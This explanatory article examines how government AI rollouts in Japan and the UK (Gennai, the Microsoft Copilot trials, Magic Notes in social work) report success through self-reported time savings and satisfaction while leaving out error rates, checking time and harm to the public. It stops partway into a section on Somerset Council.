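# What AI rollouts report as success, and what reliability evidence they leave out

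## What success figures measure and what reliability evidence would add

When a government department or company adopts an artificial intelligence (AI) tool, it usually cites one or more of four headline metrics to show that the rollout succeeded: time saved, money saved, number of users, and user satisfaction. These metrics describe the tool's effect on the organisation and its staff. Readers seldom learn from them how often the output is wrong, how serious the mistakes are, who catches them, or what happens to members of the public when nobody does.

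The gap matters most where people other than the tool's user rely on the output. A civil servant can throw away a clumsy AI summary of a meeting, but someone who receives a wrong letter about a benefit, or a wrong answer about a tax deadline, may have no way of knowing it is wrong. None of the four figures includes these people.

### The four headline metrics

Time saved measures how much faster staff work with the tool than without it. The best evidence would come from timing the work and comparing the results with those of a comparison group of similar people or cases without the tool, which show what would have happened anyway. Many announcements rely on weaker evidence, users' own estimates of the time they saved. These self-reported figures include the 26 minutes a day that the UK government announced for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and recent data from the US Census Bureau. According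 to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), about 55% of workers say they use AI on the job, and about a third of those users say it cuts the time their assignments take by one to two hours. The most common use, named by 37%, was searching for information or technical help. People who ask for information they lack are badly placed to notice a wrong answer, so some of the time they report saving may be on work that somebody will have to redo.

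Figures for money saved measure what the organisation no longer has to pay for. Sometimes the figure is based on an actual bill, such as one for a cancelled contract. Often it is just the hours saved multiplied by a wage. In that case, any flaw in the hours figure carries over to the money figure, and the saving is real only if the organisation then spends less or gets more done.

The number of users shows whether staff open the tool at all. It usually counts active users, meaning people who used the tool at least once in a stated period, so a longer period gives a larger number. *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025), a report by Japan's Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital policy, counted about 950 of the agency's roughly 1,200 staff as users of its in-house AI tool between May and July 2025. That count would include anyone who tried the tool once in May and gave up. Together, the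 users used it more than 65,000 times, an average of about 70 times each.

Satisfaction figures measure whether users are glad to have the tool, and they are a fairly good guide to whether users will keep using it. They are a poor guide to accuracy, because a user can be satisfied with an answer that nobody has yet found to be wrong.

### A survey of Japanese civil servants

Those 950 people used a tool called Gennai, which has since become one of the larger government AI rollouts. It gives civil servants more than 40 AI applications for tasks such as searching past parliamentary answers and researching the law. According to the Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI"* (2026), about 100,000 government employees were to have access from 29 May 2026, with an eventual goal of 180,000. The agency surveyed staff between 21 August and 18 September and published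 the results on 30 October. *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), reports that 71.7% of users were satisfied, that users saved an estimated 1.83 hours a week on average, and that 31.2% of respondents used Gennai rarely or never.

These percentages are shares of different groups. The survey drew 6,439 responses, but the agency asked only the 3,078 people who used Gennai at least once a week about satisfaction and time. The other 3,361, more than half, comprised 1,687 who hardly used it, 325 who had registered but never used it, and 1,349 who had not registered. The 31.2% leaves out the unregistered. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), an English summary of the results, presents the 71.7% as a share of survey respondents rather than of weekly users. Asking only regular users about satisfaction is reasonable,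 but people who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, so they are not asked. Of the 3,361 people outside the weekly group, 925 saw no need for Gennai in their work and 994 regularly used some other AI service instead.

The figure of 1.83 hours is calculated from rough answers. Users chose a range for how much their weekly working time had changed on tasks where they had introduced Gennai, and the agency replaced each range with a single value, usually its midpoint. It counted the 35.1% who chose "one to three hours less" as saving two hours each, the 10.9% who chose three to five hours as saving four, the 5.2% who chose five to ten as saving seven and a half, and the 3.2% who chose ten or more as saving ten. It entered zero for the 34.6% who saw little change and the 10.2% who did not know, and subtracted a small amount for the 0.7% whose work took longer. Weighting these values by the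 percentages does give 1.83 hours.

By the same arithmetic, the 8.4% of users who reported saving five hours or more account for almost two fifths of the average. If everyone outside the weekly group saved nothing, the average across all 6,439 respondents falls to about 0.9 hours. Nihon Jiji Shimbun points out that the agency based the saving on staff impressions, not work records. The agency also had no comparison group.

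The agency asked weekly users about difficulties. Of the 3,078, 949 (31%) had received answers of low accuracy or reliability, and 627 (20%) had found that they could not use the output without spending effort to correct it. The largest group, 1,136, reported no particular trouble. The 31% is a share of users, not an error rate, which would be the number of wrong outputs divided by all outputs checked, under a stated definition of wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each weekly user had put 70 requests to Gennai. If each of the 949 had received one bad answer, the error rate would be about 0.4%. If each had received twenty, it would be nearly 9%. The survey results are consistent with either rate, and with higher ones, because users could not report errors they did not notice. The published results, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes them, do not narrow this range.

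### What reliability consists of

Reliability is how dependably a system gives acceptable results across cases, repeated runs and changed conditions. An error rate is a natural first measure, but a single average can hide a lot of variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering and applies them to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The same dimensions apply just as well to a tool that drafts letters.

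Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time someone runs it under identical conditions. One existing measure, pass^k, credits a system with a task only if it succeeds on all k attempts. If a system succeeds on 90% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). For an office that handles the same kind of case every day, pass^k may be more useful than the average success rate.

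Robustness describes whether a system's performance declines gradually or collapses when conditions depart from normal. In public services, the unusual cases are often people with complicated lives. Two systems could both get 4% of letters wrong. One might make its mistakes at random, while the other gets nearly every letter wrong for applicants who have recently moved between two countries and makes no mistakes for anyone else. Only a breakdown of errors by type of case would show the difference.

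Predictability, in the paper's sense, is whether the system can identify when it is likely to fail. If the tool flags doubtful drafts, staff can concentrate on those; otherwise they must check every draft equally closely. The last dimension, which the paper calls safety, is how much damage an error does if nobody corrects it. Safety-critical fields set specific targets for the probability of catastrophic failures because a misspelt street name and a wrongly stopped payment each count as one error in an overall error rate.

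The paper also argues that making a system more capable does not automatically make it more reliable, so reliability needs its own evaluation. If that is right, a department cannot cite a newer, more capable model as evidence that its error problem is solved.

Two further parts of reliability, uncaught errors and the harm to those affected, depend on the people around the system. An uncaught error passes human checking and reaches a record, a decision or a member of the public. The number of uncaught errors depends on the tool's error rate and the share of errors that checkers miss, so a mediocre tool with excellent checkers can do less damage than a good tool whose users have stopped reading its output. The organisation may never hear about the harm unless the person affected complains.

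A count of reported problems is weak evidence on its own. The Digital Agency's *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), a summary of reports from 25 Japanese ministries and agencies on their generative AI systems, records no "risk cases" up to the end of December 2025. That is reassuring about conspicuous failures, but the count has no denominator, and its value depends on what the ministries treat as a risk case and how hard they look for one.

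### An invented example: 1,000 letters

An invented example shows how these quantities fit together. A department uses AI to draft 1,000 letters, and each draft saves 20 minutes of writing, or 333 hours in all. Staff then spend 5 minutes per letter checking the drafts and fixing the errors they find, which takes 83 hours. Four per cent of the drafts, or 40 letters, contain an error. Staff catch three quarters of these, so 10 faulty letters go out. Each takes the department 5 hours to put right, including a phone call, a file search, an apology and a new letter, for a total of 50 hours. The net saving is 333 − 83 − 50 = 200 hours.

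In general terms,

net saving = N × (s − c) − N × e × m × r

where N is the number of letters, s the writing time saved on each, c the checking time, e the error rate, m the share of errors that checkers miss, and r the repair time for each uncaught error. A headline figure of 333 hours needs only N and s. The rest of the formula is what reliability evidence would supply, together with a record of the checking time.

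The case still favours the tool, and 200 hours is a good result. The trouble is that the 333 hours would look exactly the same if the checking were worse:

| | Checkers catch three quarters | Checkers catch half | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time saved (hours) | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| Checking time (hours) | 83 | 83 | 0 |
| Faulty letters sent | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Repair time (hours) | 50 | 100 | 200 |
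| Net saving (hours) | 200 | 150 | 133 |

A department that subtracted checking time but ignored repairs would also be misled. It would report 250 hours saved with checking and 333 without, so the tool would appear most successful without checking, when 40 faulty letters go out and the true saving is smallest. Staff who answer a survey soon after using a tool have much the same problem, because repairs come later and may fall to another team.

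The net saving also depends heavily on how severe the errors are. With 10 uncaught errors, the whole saving disappears if each takes 25 hours to repair, which is plausible if the errors lead to appeals. The formula also counts only the department's hours, so it leaves out the harm to a recipient who misses a deadline or goes a month without money because of one of those 10 letters. To measure that harm, the department would have to find out who received the letters and what happened next.

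### Why error rates are scarce

The simplest explanation is that these figures are cheap to collect. Software logs who signed in, so a dashboard can show the number of users at almost no expense. A survey costs little more; the Digital Agency ran its 22 questions through Microsoft Forms. Simple multiplication then turns the replies into figures for hours and money.

Measuring an error rate takes far more work. Somebody has to decide what counts as wrong, establish the correct answer for each case, and find reviewers who know the subject well enough to judge. To measure an error rate of around 4% to within one percentage point, with the usual 95% confidence, a department needs a random sample of roughly 1,500 letters. If an expert spends 15 minutes on each, the review takes about 370 hours, more than the tool saved on the first 1,000 letters in the invented case. A small pilot could hardly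 justify that much work, but a department that sends 100,000 letters a year easily could.

Some uses also have no agreed correct answer. The benefit Gennai's users named most often was getting a first draft quickly, which 1,498 of them mentioned. A rough draft that an expert rewrites may contain mistakes that never matter, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about which to count. Gennai has more than 40 applications, so a single error rate for all of them would mean little. It would be sensible to measure errors in the few uses where a mistake can reach the public. A published inventory of the AI systems an organisation uses could help outsiders identify those uses.

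A fair defence of the headline metrics is that an early pilot may be meant only to test adoption. Staff have to use a tool before anyone can learn much about how it performs in real work, and if they ignore it there is no point in an expensive review. *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), a set of Digital Agency slides from September, quotes Japan's AI plan of December 2025, which makes everyday use by civil servants an explicit aim. The survey asked good questions for testing adoption. Its most useful finding may be that 1,166 of the people who rarely or never used Gennai did not know how to use it, a problem that training can fix.

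The defence covers claims about adoption, but the August 2026 version of *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* also lists demonstrating the value of highly reliable AI to society among Gennai's purposes. Figures for use and satisfaction cannot establish that. In response to the complaints about accuracy, the agency opened an environment on 20 October that lets users check the web pages and files behind an answer. A second survey will follow around January 2027. A drop in complaints would be encouraging, but it would still measure how many users complain rather than how often answers are wrong.

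The tool is also moving into work where accuracy matters more. In late October the agency released a prototype that drafts ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, Japan's parliament. AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026) describes it as a trial of usefulness and output quality during the current session, ahead of a full launch in January, and notes the agency's warning that generative AI can produce false statements that look credible. Japan's disaster minister, Matsumoto, told the Diet that staff draft an answer with Gennai and check the facts before the minister reviews and approves it, Digital Today reported. This human checking is the safeguard, but how many errors get through it is unknown. So far, the 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries who are evaluating the prototype have given opinions on screen layout, ease of use and the functions they need. They could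 also mark a sample of drafts for errors, before and after the fact-check, to measure how many remain.

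## Microsoft Copilot in the UK civil service

The UK government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot using survey questions much like those Japan later used for Gennai. Several UK departments also published their own evaluations, so readers can see how the headline metric changes with the method. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts text, summarises meetings and email threads, and searches files the user has permission to open.

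The largest trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024, with the Government Digital Service (GDS) arranging licences for 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. GDS published the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* on 2 June 2025, and ministers announced an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

### How GDS reached 26 minutes

Towards the end of the trial, GDS surveyed users, and 7,115 replied. In one question, GDS asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. The options ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS replaced each range with its midpoint, counted everyone in the top range as saving 60 minutes, and took the average. The result was 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days over a full working year.

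The 60-minute cap lowers the reported average, since someone who saved two hours counts as saving only one. But the scale had no option for lost time, which raises the average. Someone who spent 20 minutes a day repairing Copilot's drafts had to give the same answer as someone who saved four minutes. This flaw probably has a modest effect by itself. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, and if all of them had lost 15 minutes a day, the average would fall only to about 23 minutes.

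The people who did not reply matter far more. There were 12,885 of them, nearly two thirds of the licence holders. If none of them saved any time, the average across all 20,000 would be

26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 9 minutes a day.

This is a sensitivity check, not an estimate, because many non-respondents used Copilot and some of them must have saved time. But there is good reason to think respondents were keener on the tool than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas around 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If respondents judged their own savings correctly and nobody else lost time overall, the true average is above 9 minutes and probably below 26.

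These doubts were missing from the announcements. UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a ministerial statement made on the day of publication, credits the trial with a "robust methodology" and gives the 26 minutes without mentioning that users estimated it themselves. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* converts the saving into 1,130 people gaining a full year, every year. That figure assumes that all 20,000 licence holders save 13 days each in a year of 230 working days. Counting only the people who answered the survey gives about 400. A note at the foot of Microsoft's announcement discloses that the savings were self-reported, but describes them as averaged across all 20,000 licence holders, most of whom did not answer the survey. Computer Weekly's coverage of a Copilot roll-out at the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC),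 described the trial as "demonstrating" that civil servants could save nearly two weeks a year.

GDS was more careful in its own report. It advised reading the self-reported savings alongside other research and acknowledged that it could not establish how staff spent the time they saved. One of its research questions was whether AI tools improve the quality of work, but the evidence it collected was users' opinions. Some users worried about incorrect information. A human resources team member warned that mistakes in grievance cases or performance reviews could damage the organisation's reputation, and a finance participant complained that Copilot often drew on outside sources with no built-in verification. The report does not include an error rate, the number of people who received a wrong answer, or how long users spent checking Copilot's output.

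### Eighty per cent adoption, or one action a day

GDS also reported that 83% of licence holders were using Copilot by the end of October and that adoption then stayed at around 80%. It counted people as active users if they had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, based on data for 14,500 of the 20,000 licence holders. Most of this activity was in Teams, where adoption peaked at 71%. Adoption in Excel and PowerPoint never passed 24%.

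The Department for Business and Trade (DBT), one of the 12 organisations, ran its own study of its 1,000 licences over the same three months. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found that 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week, and about 30% on an average working day. Users took an average of 72 actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day.

The different definitions of an active user could alone account for most of the difference between 80% and 30%, though DBT's staff may also have been less enthusiastic than those elsewhere. Someone who asks Copilot to tidy up one email a month is an active user all year under the GDS definition, but counts as active on only about one working day in twenty under DBT's daily measure.

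The number of actions also allows a rough check of the time savings. If DBT's users had saved 26 minutes a day from 1.14 actions, each action would have saved about 23 minutes. That is believable for summarising a long meeting, but much less so for an email.

### What DBT subtracted

DBT gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and allocated the rest at random. It then asked licence holders to keep a diary of every task they used Copilot for during one week in November 2024. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, and 82% of these came from volunteers. The diaries covered 1,424 tasks.

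For each task in the diary, people recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The difference is the usual measure of self-reported time saving. They also answered two less common questions: whether they used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence.

DBT used the answers to correct for wasted and extra work. If someone threw the output away, or did the task only because Copilot was there, DBT treated all the time spent on it as lost. For example, if an official expected a chart to take two hours and made it with Copilot in 30 minutes, DBT would count a saving of an hour and a half. If the official then discarded the chart, DBT would count a loss of half an hour instead.

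The effect on the average saving per task, in hours, was large for some kinds of work. The biggest reductions come first:

| Task | Before adjustment | Adjusted for unused outputs | Adjusted for unused outputs and novel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
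| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Meeting notes and summaries | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The time saved on drafting hardly changes, presumably because officials had to write those documents anyway and used what Copilot produced. The time saved on data analysis drops from 2.0 hours to 0.6, mostly because people were doing analysis they would not otherwise have attempted. Image generation goes from saving 1.5 hours to losing 0.5 hours, mostly because people did not use the images.

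DBT recommends using the last column, which is the right one for measuring how much of their week staff got back. But this method counts novel tasks only as time spent, and some of them were probably worth doing. For example, an analysis that nobody previously had time for may improve a decision.

Multiplying the adjusted averages by the number of tasks of each kind gives roughly 610 hours saved for the week. That is about two hours per diary, or 24 minutes a working day, which is close to the GDS figure. Without the adjustments, the diaries would give more than 55 minutes a day. If the two thirds of licence holders who returned no diary saved nothing, the adjusted average across all licence holders falls to about 8 minutes a day. DBT warns against comparing its findings with other departments' because their methods and aims differed, so the similarity to the GDS figure may be a coincidence.

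All these numbers depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken without Copilot. DBT's analysts removed some entries, including several where the respondent had apparently entered minutes instead of hours.

### Timing people and marking their work

To check the diary evidence, DBT ran 11 sessions in February and March 2025 in which staff shared their screens while doing made-up tasks. Six participants used Copilot and five did not. Some analysed a small dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide, while others summarised two reports and wrote a short email to senior colleagues about them. The researchers timed each task from the recordings. A second analyst, who did not know which participants had used Copilot, marked each output from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect) for accuracy and for quality, which covered things like tone and formatting.

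| Task | Time, with Copilot | Time, without | Accuracy, with Copilot | Accuracy, without | Quality, with Copilot | Quality, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Report summary | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Copilot users finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner than people working without it, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. A survey of time saved would have counted the Copilot slides as a success. Copilot did best on report summaries, where its users took less than a third of the time and produced more accurate work.

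The Excel result conflicts most with self-reported time savings. In their diaries, people reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, and they were satisfied with it in at least 74% of those tasks. In the observed Excel tasks, Copilot users were slower than non-users and gave worse answers. This is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of accuracy, though the diary keepers may still have been right, since they were different people doing different work.

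There were only eleven sessions. Three people with Copilot and three without did the spreadsheet and slide tasks, and only two people without Copilot summarised the reports. One poor Excel user or one very slow reader could account for much of a difference between the groups. DBT says to treat the results with caution and use them only to supplement its other findings.

DBT is less cautious in its conclusion, where it argues that the sessions showed trends similar to the diaries, which suggests that bias had little effect on the reported savings. That seems generous, because DBT notes in its discussion of the results that two of the four tasks conflicted with the diaries. The sessions do show that a department can measure accuracy without using much staff time. A hundred sessions would take a hundred hours plus the marking, which is small compared with the work of supporting 1,000 licence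 holders for three months.

### Why 22% is not an error rate

DBT also asked diary keepers whether they had ever encountered "false or misleading information presented as fact" while using Copilot. Of these, 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% did not know, 22% did not answer and 3% had not used the tool. Excluding the last two groups, 29% said yes.

Like the Gennai complaints about accuracy, this figure is a share of users, not an error rate, and it depends on which mistakes they noticed. It could rise even as the tool improved if training made users better at spotting mistakes.

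It therefore matters whether users looked for errors, but the evaluation provides only patchy evidence on this. Some interviewees admitted that they did not check every output, especially when they did not plan to share it. The diary included a question for every task about whether the user had checked Copilot's output. DBT could have used the answers to report the share of outputs that nobody reviewed, but it published only a category that combines those outputs with cases where checking with and without Copilot was "not comparable". This category covers 15% of data analysis tasks and 36% of scheduling tasks.

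In the diaries, 51% of entries for emails reported that checking took less time than usual, while 30% of those for presentations and 29% of those for code reviews reported that it took longer. Less checking could mean that the drafts had fewer errors or that users had become complacent, and without an error rate we can't tell which. DBT nevertheless concludes, from what users noticed and remembered, that Copilot's outputs are "mostly accurate". That may well be true of the simple writing tasks that made up much of the use.

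In the same evaluation, DBT found no robust evidence that time savings had led to higher productivity. It explains that productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it. It had no measurements from before the pilot, and its evidence from colleagues came from six people without licences, who had not noticed any improvement. A study this limited could easily have missed a real gain, so the finding does not show that Copilot made no difference to output.

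### A comparison group at the welfare department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, compared the time savings of Copilot users with those of a large group of non-users, which neither GDS nor DBT did. It gave out 3,549 licences between October 2024 and March 2025, and 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence replied to its survey. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports a headline saving of 19 minutes a day.

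The comparison group makes this a better design, but the two groups were not very similar. DWP gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and these licence holders were much more interested in AI than the comparison group. DWP used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for measured differences between people.

The estimated saving depends heavily on whether DWP adjusts for interest in AI. It is 10 minutes a day with no adjustments and 11 after adjusting for directorate, grade, gender, age, type of job and health. Adding interest in AI raises it to 19. DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI might spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, perhaps because they like to experiment or refine their work, which would mean the unadjusted comparison hides some of the benefit.

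That is possible, and DWP deserves credit for choosing its final model before it collected the data. But it asked users how interested they had been in Copilot after they had used it for months, and a good experience could easily have influenced what they remembered. DWP also warns that enthusiasm among volunteers may lead to an overestimate of the benefits, yet its adjustment for enthusiasm nearly doubles the estimate. The published margins of error, 7 to 12 minutes for the first figure and 17 to 22 for the last, do not overlap, so the choice of what to adjust for matters more here than chance.

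It is also unclear whether 19 minutes is a total for the day. DWP asked about eight routine tasks, converted each answer to minutes using the bottom of its range, and averaged across the tasks. The estimates for each task run from 9 minutes for transcribing or summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. Their average is 19.4, which suggests that the headline metric is the saving on a typical task. Adding them up instead gives 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe given that only 30% of users claimed to save more than an hour. DWP also describes the underlying measure inconsistently, as time saved in one place and time spent in another. Comparing the 19 minutes with GDS's 26 is therefore risky, because the two figures may not measure the same thing.

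DWP did not measure the quality of users' work, only what users thought of it. In the survey, 73% agreed that their work had improved. The statistical analysis found an increase of 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, but this measured how satisfied people were with the quality of their own output. The comparison group strengthens the evidence about satisfaction but provides none about accuracy. Similarly, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting summaries as good or very good, but nobody compared a sample of summaries with recordings. In interviews, users said they routinely checked and edited the output, and one felt that checking had cancelled out the benefit on a particular task.

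DWP also restricted the trial to central office staff and gave Jobcentre staff no access, so its results don't show whether claimants received better or worse advice. This restriction is difficult to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement, which describes DWP work coaches using Copilot to personalise advice for jobseekers and quotes a work coach "involved in the trial".

HMRC dealt with the problem of volunteers more directly by allocating 3,000 licences at random across roles, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. It then adjusted the reported savings for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey, which gave about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a working day. People still estimated their own savings, so the figure could be too high or too low. But HMRC addressed two of the main weaknesses in the GDS figure, and its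 result is less than half as large.

### The NHS's 43 minutes

The biggest claim came from the health service. In October 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care announced that a Copilot trial in 90 NHS organisations, involving more than 30,000 staff, had found savings of 43 minutes per person per day, which it converted into five weeks per person per year. Healthcare Management's *NHS AI trial delivers 'unprecedented' time and cost savings* took the word "unprecedented" from the department. NHS England has since begun rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* notes that the method behind the 43-minute figure was never published.

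A freedom of information request later revealed some of it. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves "43 Minutes a Day"?*, drawing on an article in the magazine *Private Eye*, reports that the figure came from 86 case studies, or 69 according to another passage in the same document. The participating organisations had nominated these as success stories, and the staff involved had estimated their own savings. The consultancy Accenture, which sells Copilot implementation to the UK government, wrote the evaluation.

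If this account is right, the 43 minutes is something close to an average of the best examples that employers could find, not an average for the 30,000 people in the trial. Eighty-six cases would be under 0.3% of participants, but the way they were selected is a bigger problem than the small number, because a random sample of 86 people would still give a rough but fair picture. Collecting more nominated successes, even a thousand, would not correct the bias.

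The same document apparently contains two lower figures, 33 minutes a day and four hours a month. Four hours a month is about 12 minutes a working day, which happens to match HMRC's result. Nobody seems to have measured the four-hour figure either, so Office Watch goes too far in calling it "the real number". The gap is still important because, across 505,000 staff, 43 minutes a day would be about 7.8 million hours a month, and four hours a month would be about 2 million.

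The lower figure, four hours a month, might be enough to justify the purchase. Office Watch puts the deal at around £120 million, or about £240 per person. Even if that bought only one year of access, the NHS would break even on the licences if each of the 48 hours saved per person were worth £5. This assumes that the savings are real and that staff use the time well, and it leaves out the costs of training, support and errors.

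Errors could do more harm in the NHS than in a Whitehall office. Microsoft lists drafting patient letters among the intended uses and suggests that NHS trusts could build their own automated agents to speed up complaint handling. A wrong date or dose in such a letter could harm a patient. The published figures on time don't show how often drafts contain such errors or how many of them staff catch before a letter goes out.

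### The £45 billion

Ministers often mention AI trials alongside a much larger figure, the £45 billion a year that digital technology could save across the public sector. Microsoft's announcement does the same, and a note to it breaks the total into £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving transactions to cheaper online channels, and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion rather than £45 billion, presumably because of rounding.

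The estimate comes from the government's *State of Digital Government Review*, which gave no breakdown of how it reached the total. At an October 2025 hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025), the chair, Chi Onwurah, said that the responsible department, when pressed, had replied that its method assumed 100% of routine tasks could be automated. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, replied that he did not know what a routine task was and doubted that the government did.

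The Copilot trials give little support for assuming 100%. Scheduling is among the most routine office tasks, yet in DBT's diaries it took longer with Copilot than without. Newer tools will do better, but an estimate of savings should allow for the staff who supervise the automation and correct its mistakes.

Davies distinguished between savings that lower spending and savings that provide better services for the same money. Saving £45 billion in the first sense would require large cuts in staff or investment, because that is where most of the money goes. The second sense is more achievable. The same distinction applies to the 26 minutes, and so far the evidence from Copilot points to the second kind of saving. In DWP's survey, 89% of the users who saved time said they used it for other work. DBT's interviewees mentioned strategic tasks, training and a lunchtime walk. These uses may all be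 worthwhile, but they don't reduce the wage bill.

Davies estimated that the efficiency plans individual departments published with the 2025 spending review add up to about £8 billion or £9 billion, which he thought much more reasonable than £45 billion. About three quarters of the plans mention AI, but they give few details of what each initiative should save. He also suspected that the easiest short-term gains would come from working wi-fi and laptops that do not take 30 minutes to start.

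### *Measuring up* and the case for better evidence

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, published *Measuring up*, a briefing on such claims by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies that looks at productivity research across the UK public sector. In an article on the main findings, Imogen Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, writes that *Measuring up* criticises studies that ask people to estimate the time they saved without letting them answer that a task took longer. Parker adds that people are known to be very poor at reporting how they use their time.

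The institute says it does not mean to single out particular studies, but the description fits the GDS survey closely. Other criticisms apply to the Copilot trials. Parker objects that AI companies help shape both the research and its presentation, and the NHS evaluation appears to be an example. Researchers seldom follow up after a pilot ends, and the GDS trial lasted three months, the last of which ran into Christmas. Few studies include the technology's full lifetime cost. DBT, for instance, left value for money to a separate assessment.

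*Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) quotes the briefing's warning that a single productivity estimate can contribute to decisions "to spend billions" and lock in technology for years. According to the briefing, the civil service is also developing tools to automate current methods of estimating productivity, which would spread any flaws in those methods more widely.

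They want researchers to publish ranges instead of single headline figures, to check self-reported time against observed work, and to track error rates and service quality alongside time and cost. GDS could easily have done the first in the cross-government trial by announcing that the 7,115 survey respondents thought they saved 26 minutes a day, and that the average for all 20,000 licence holders could be much lower. The other two take more effort, but DBT showed how to do both on a small scale. The institute's research on AI note-taking in social work found large differences in how long professionals spent checking transcripts. This is a reason to record checking time for each user, not just an average.

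Markson's report includes no response from the government. The nearest thing to one is work already under way. Parker welcomes new government programmes to experiment with methods, and plans for an AI Economics Institute modelled on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Some departments had improved their methods without being told to. DWP added a comparison group and HMRC allocated licences at random. Both changes produce better estimates of time saved, but to learn about errors, someone would have to check a sample of Copilot's output for mistakes. Gennai's draft answers for ministers still need the same check.

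## AI note-taking in UK social work

Many social workers now use AI tools that listen to a conversation and write the record of it. People mostly use Copilot to help with their own work, but these records are about somebody else, often a child or a vulnerable adult, and managers, other agencies and courts may rely on them for years.

The best-known of these tools is Magic Notes, which the company Beam first developed for its own caseworkers. According to Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam's AI tool in social care*, 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations now use it. The tool is attractive because social workers spend, according to Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), only about 20% of their working week face to face with the people they support.

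### From conversation to case record

A social worker records the conversation on a phone or laptop, and the software transcribes it. According to Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes*, a language model then turns the transcript into a summary and a list of actions, using prompts the council has agreed. Staff at Newcastle City Council can review and edit this draft before copying it into the council's case management system.

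Accents, dialects, noisy hospital wards and families talking over one another all cause transcription errors. An interpreter can also introduce a mistake before the software transcribes anything. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two medical note-taking tools on simulated appointments that included 20 interpreter errors. One tool carried 11 of them into its notes and the other 12.

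The summary can be wrong even if the transcript is perfect, because the model has to select what matters. It may leave out an important fact, invent one, or emphasise the wrong things. At CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave the example of a record that mentions the weather or someone's pets when it should be about parents whose arguments are distressing their child.

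The template affects what the model keeps. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council, told the webinar that Magic Notes' general meeting template includes small talk about football, while the formal supervision template removes it. The council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes so that the drafts would follow the council's best practice.

Wrong emphasis in an AI summary is probably the hardest fault to catch, because every sentence may be true. Social Work Today's *'Biased outputs' and 'hallucinations'* (2026) describes a study of an English council's care records in which some AI models consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's. A social worker who reads one summary at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern.

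Dumfries and Galloway has Beam delete recordings and transcripts within 90 days. This protects people's privacy, but afterwards nobody can compare the written record with what was said.

### Somerset's announcement

Somerset Council tried Magic Notes with 20 staff in children's social care and its business support team, and announced a wider rollout in September 2025. Practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week, and business support staff 5 hours. Staff submitted assessments and reports 65% faster, weekly administrative time fell by 46%, and 95% of pilot staff, presumably 19 of the 20, wanted to keep the tool.

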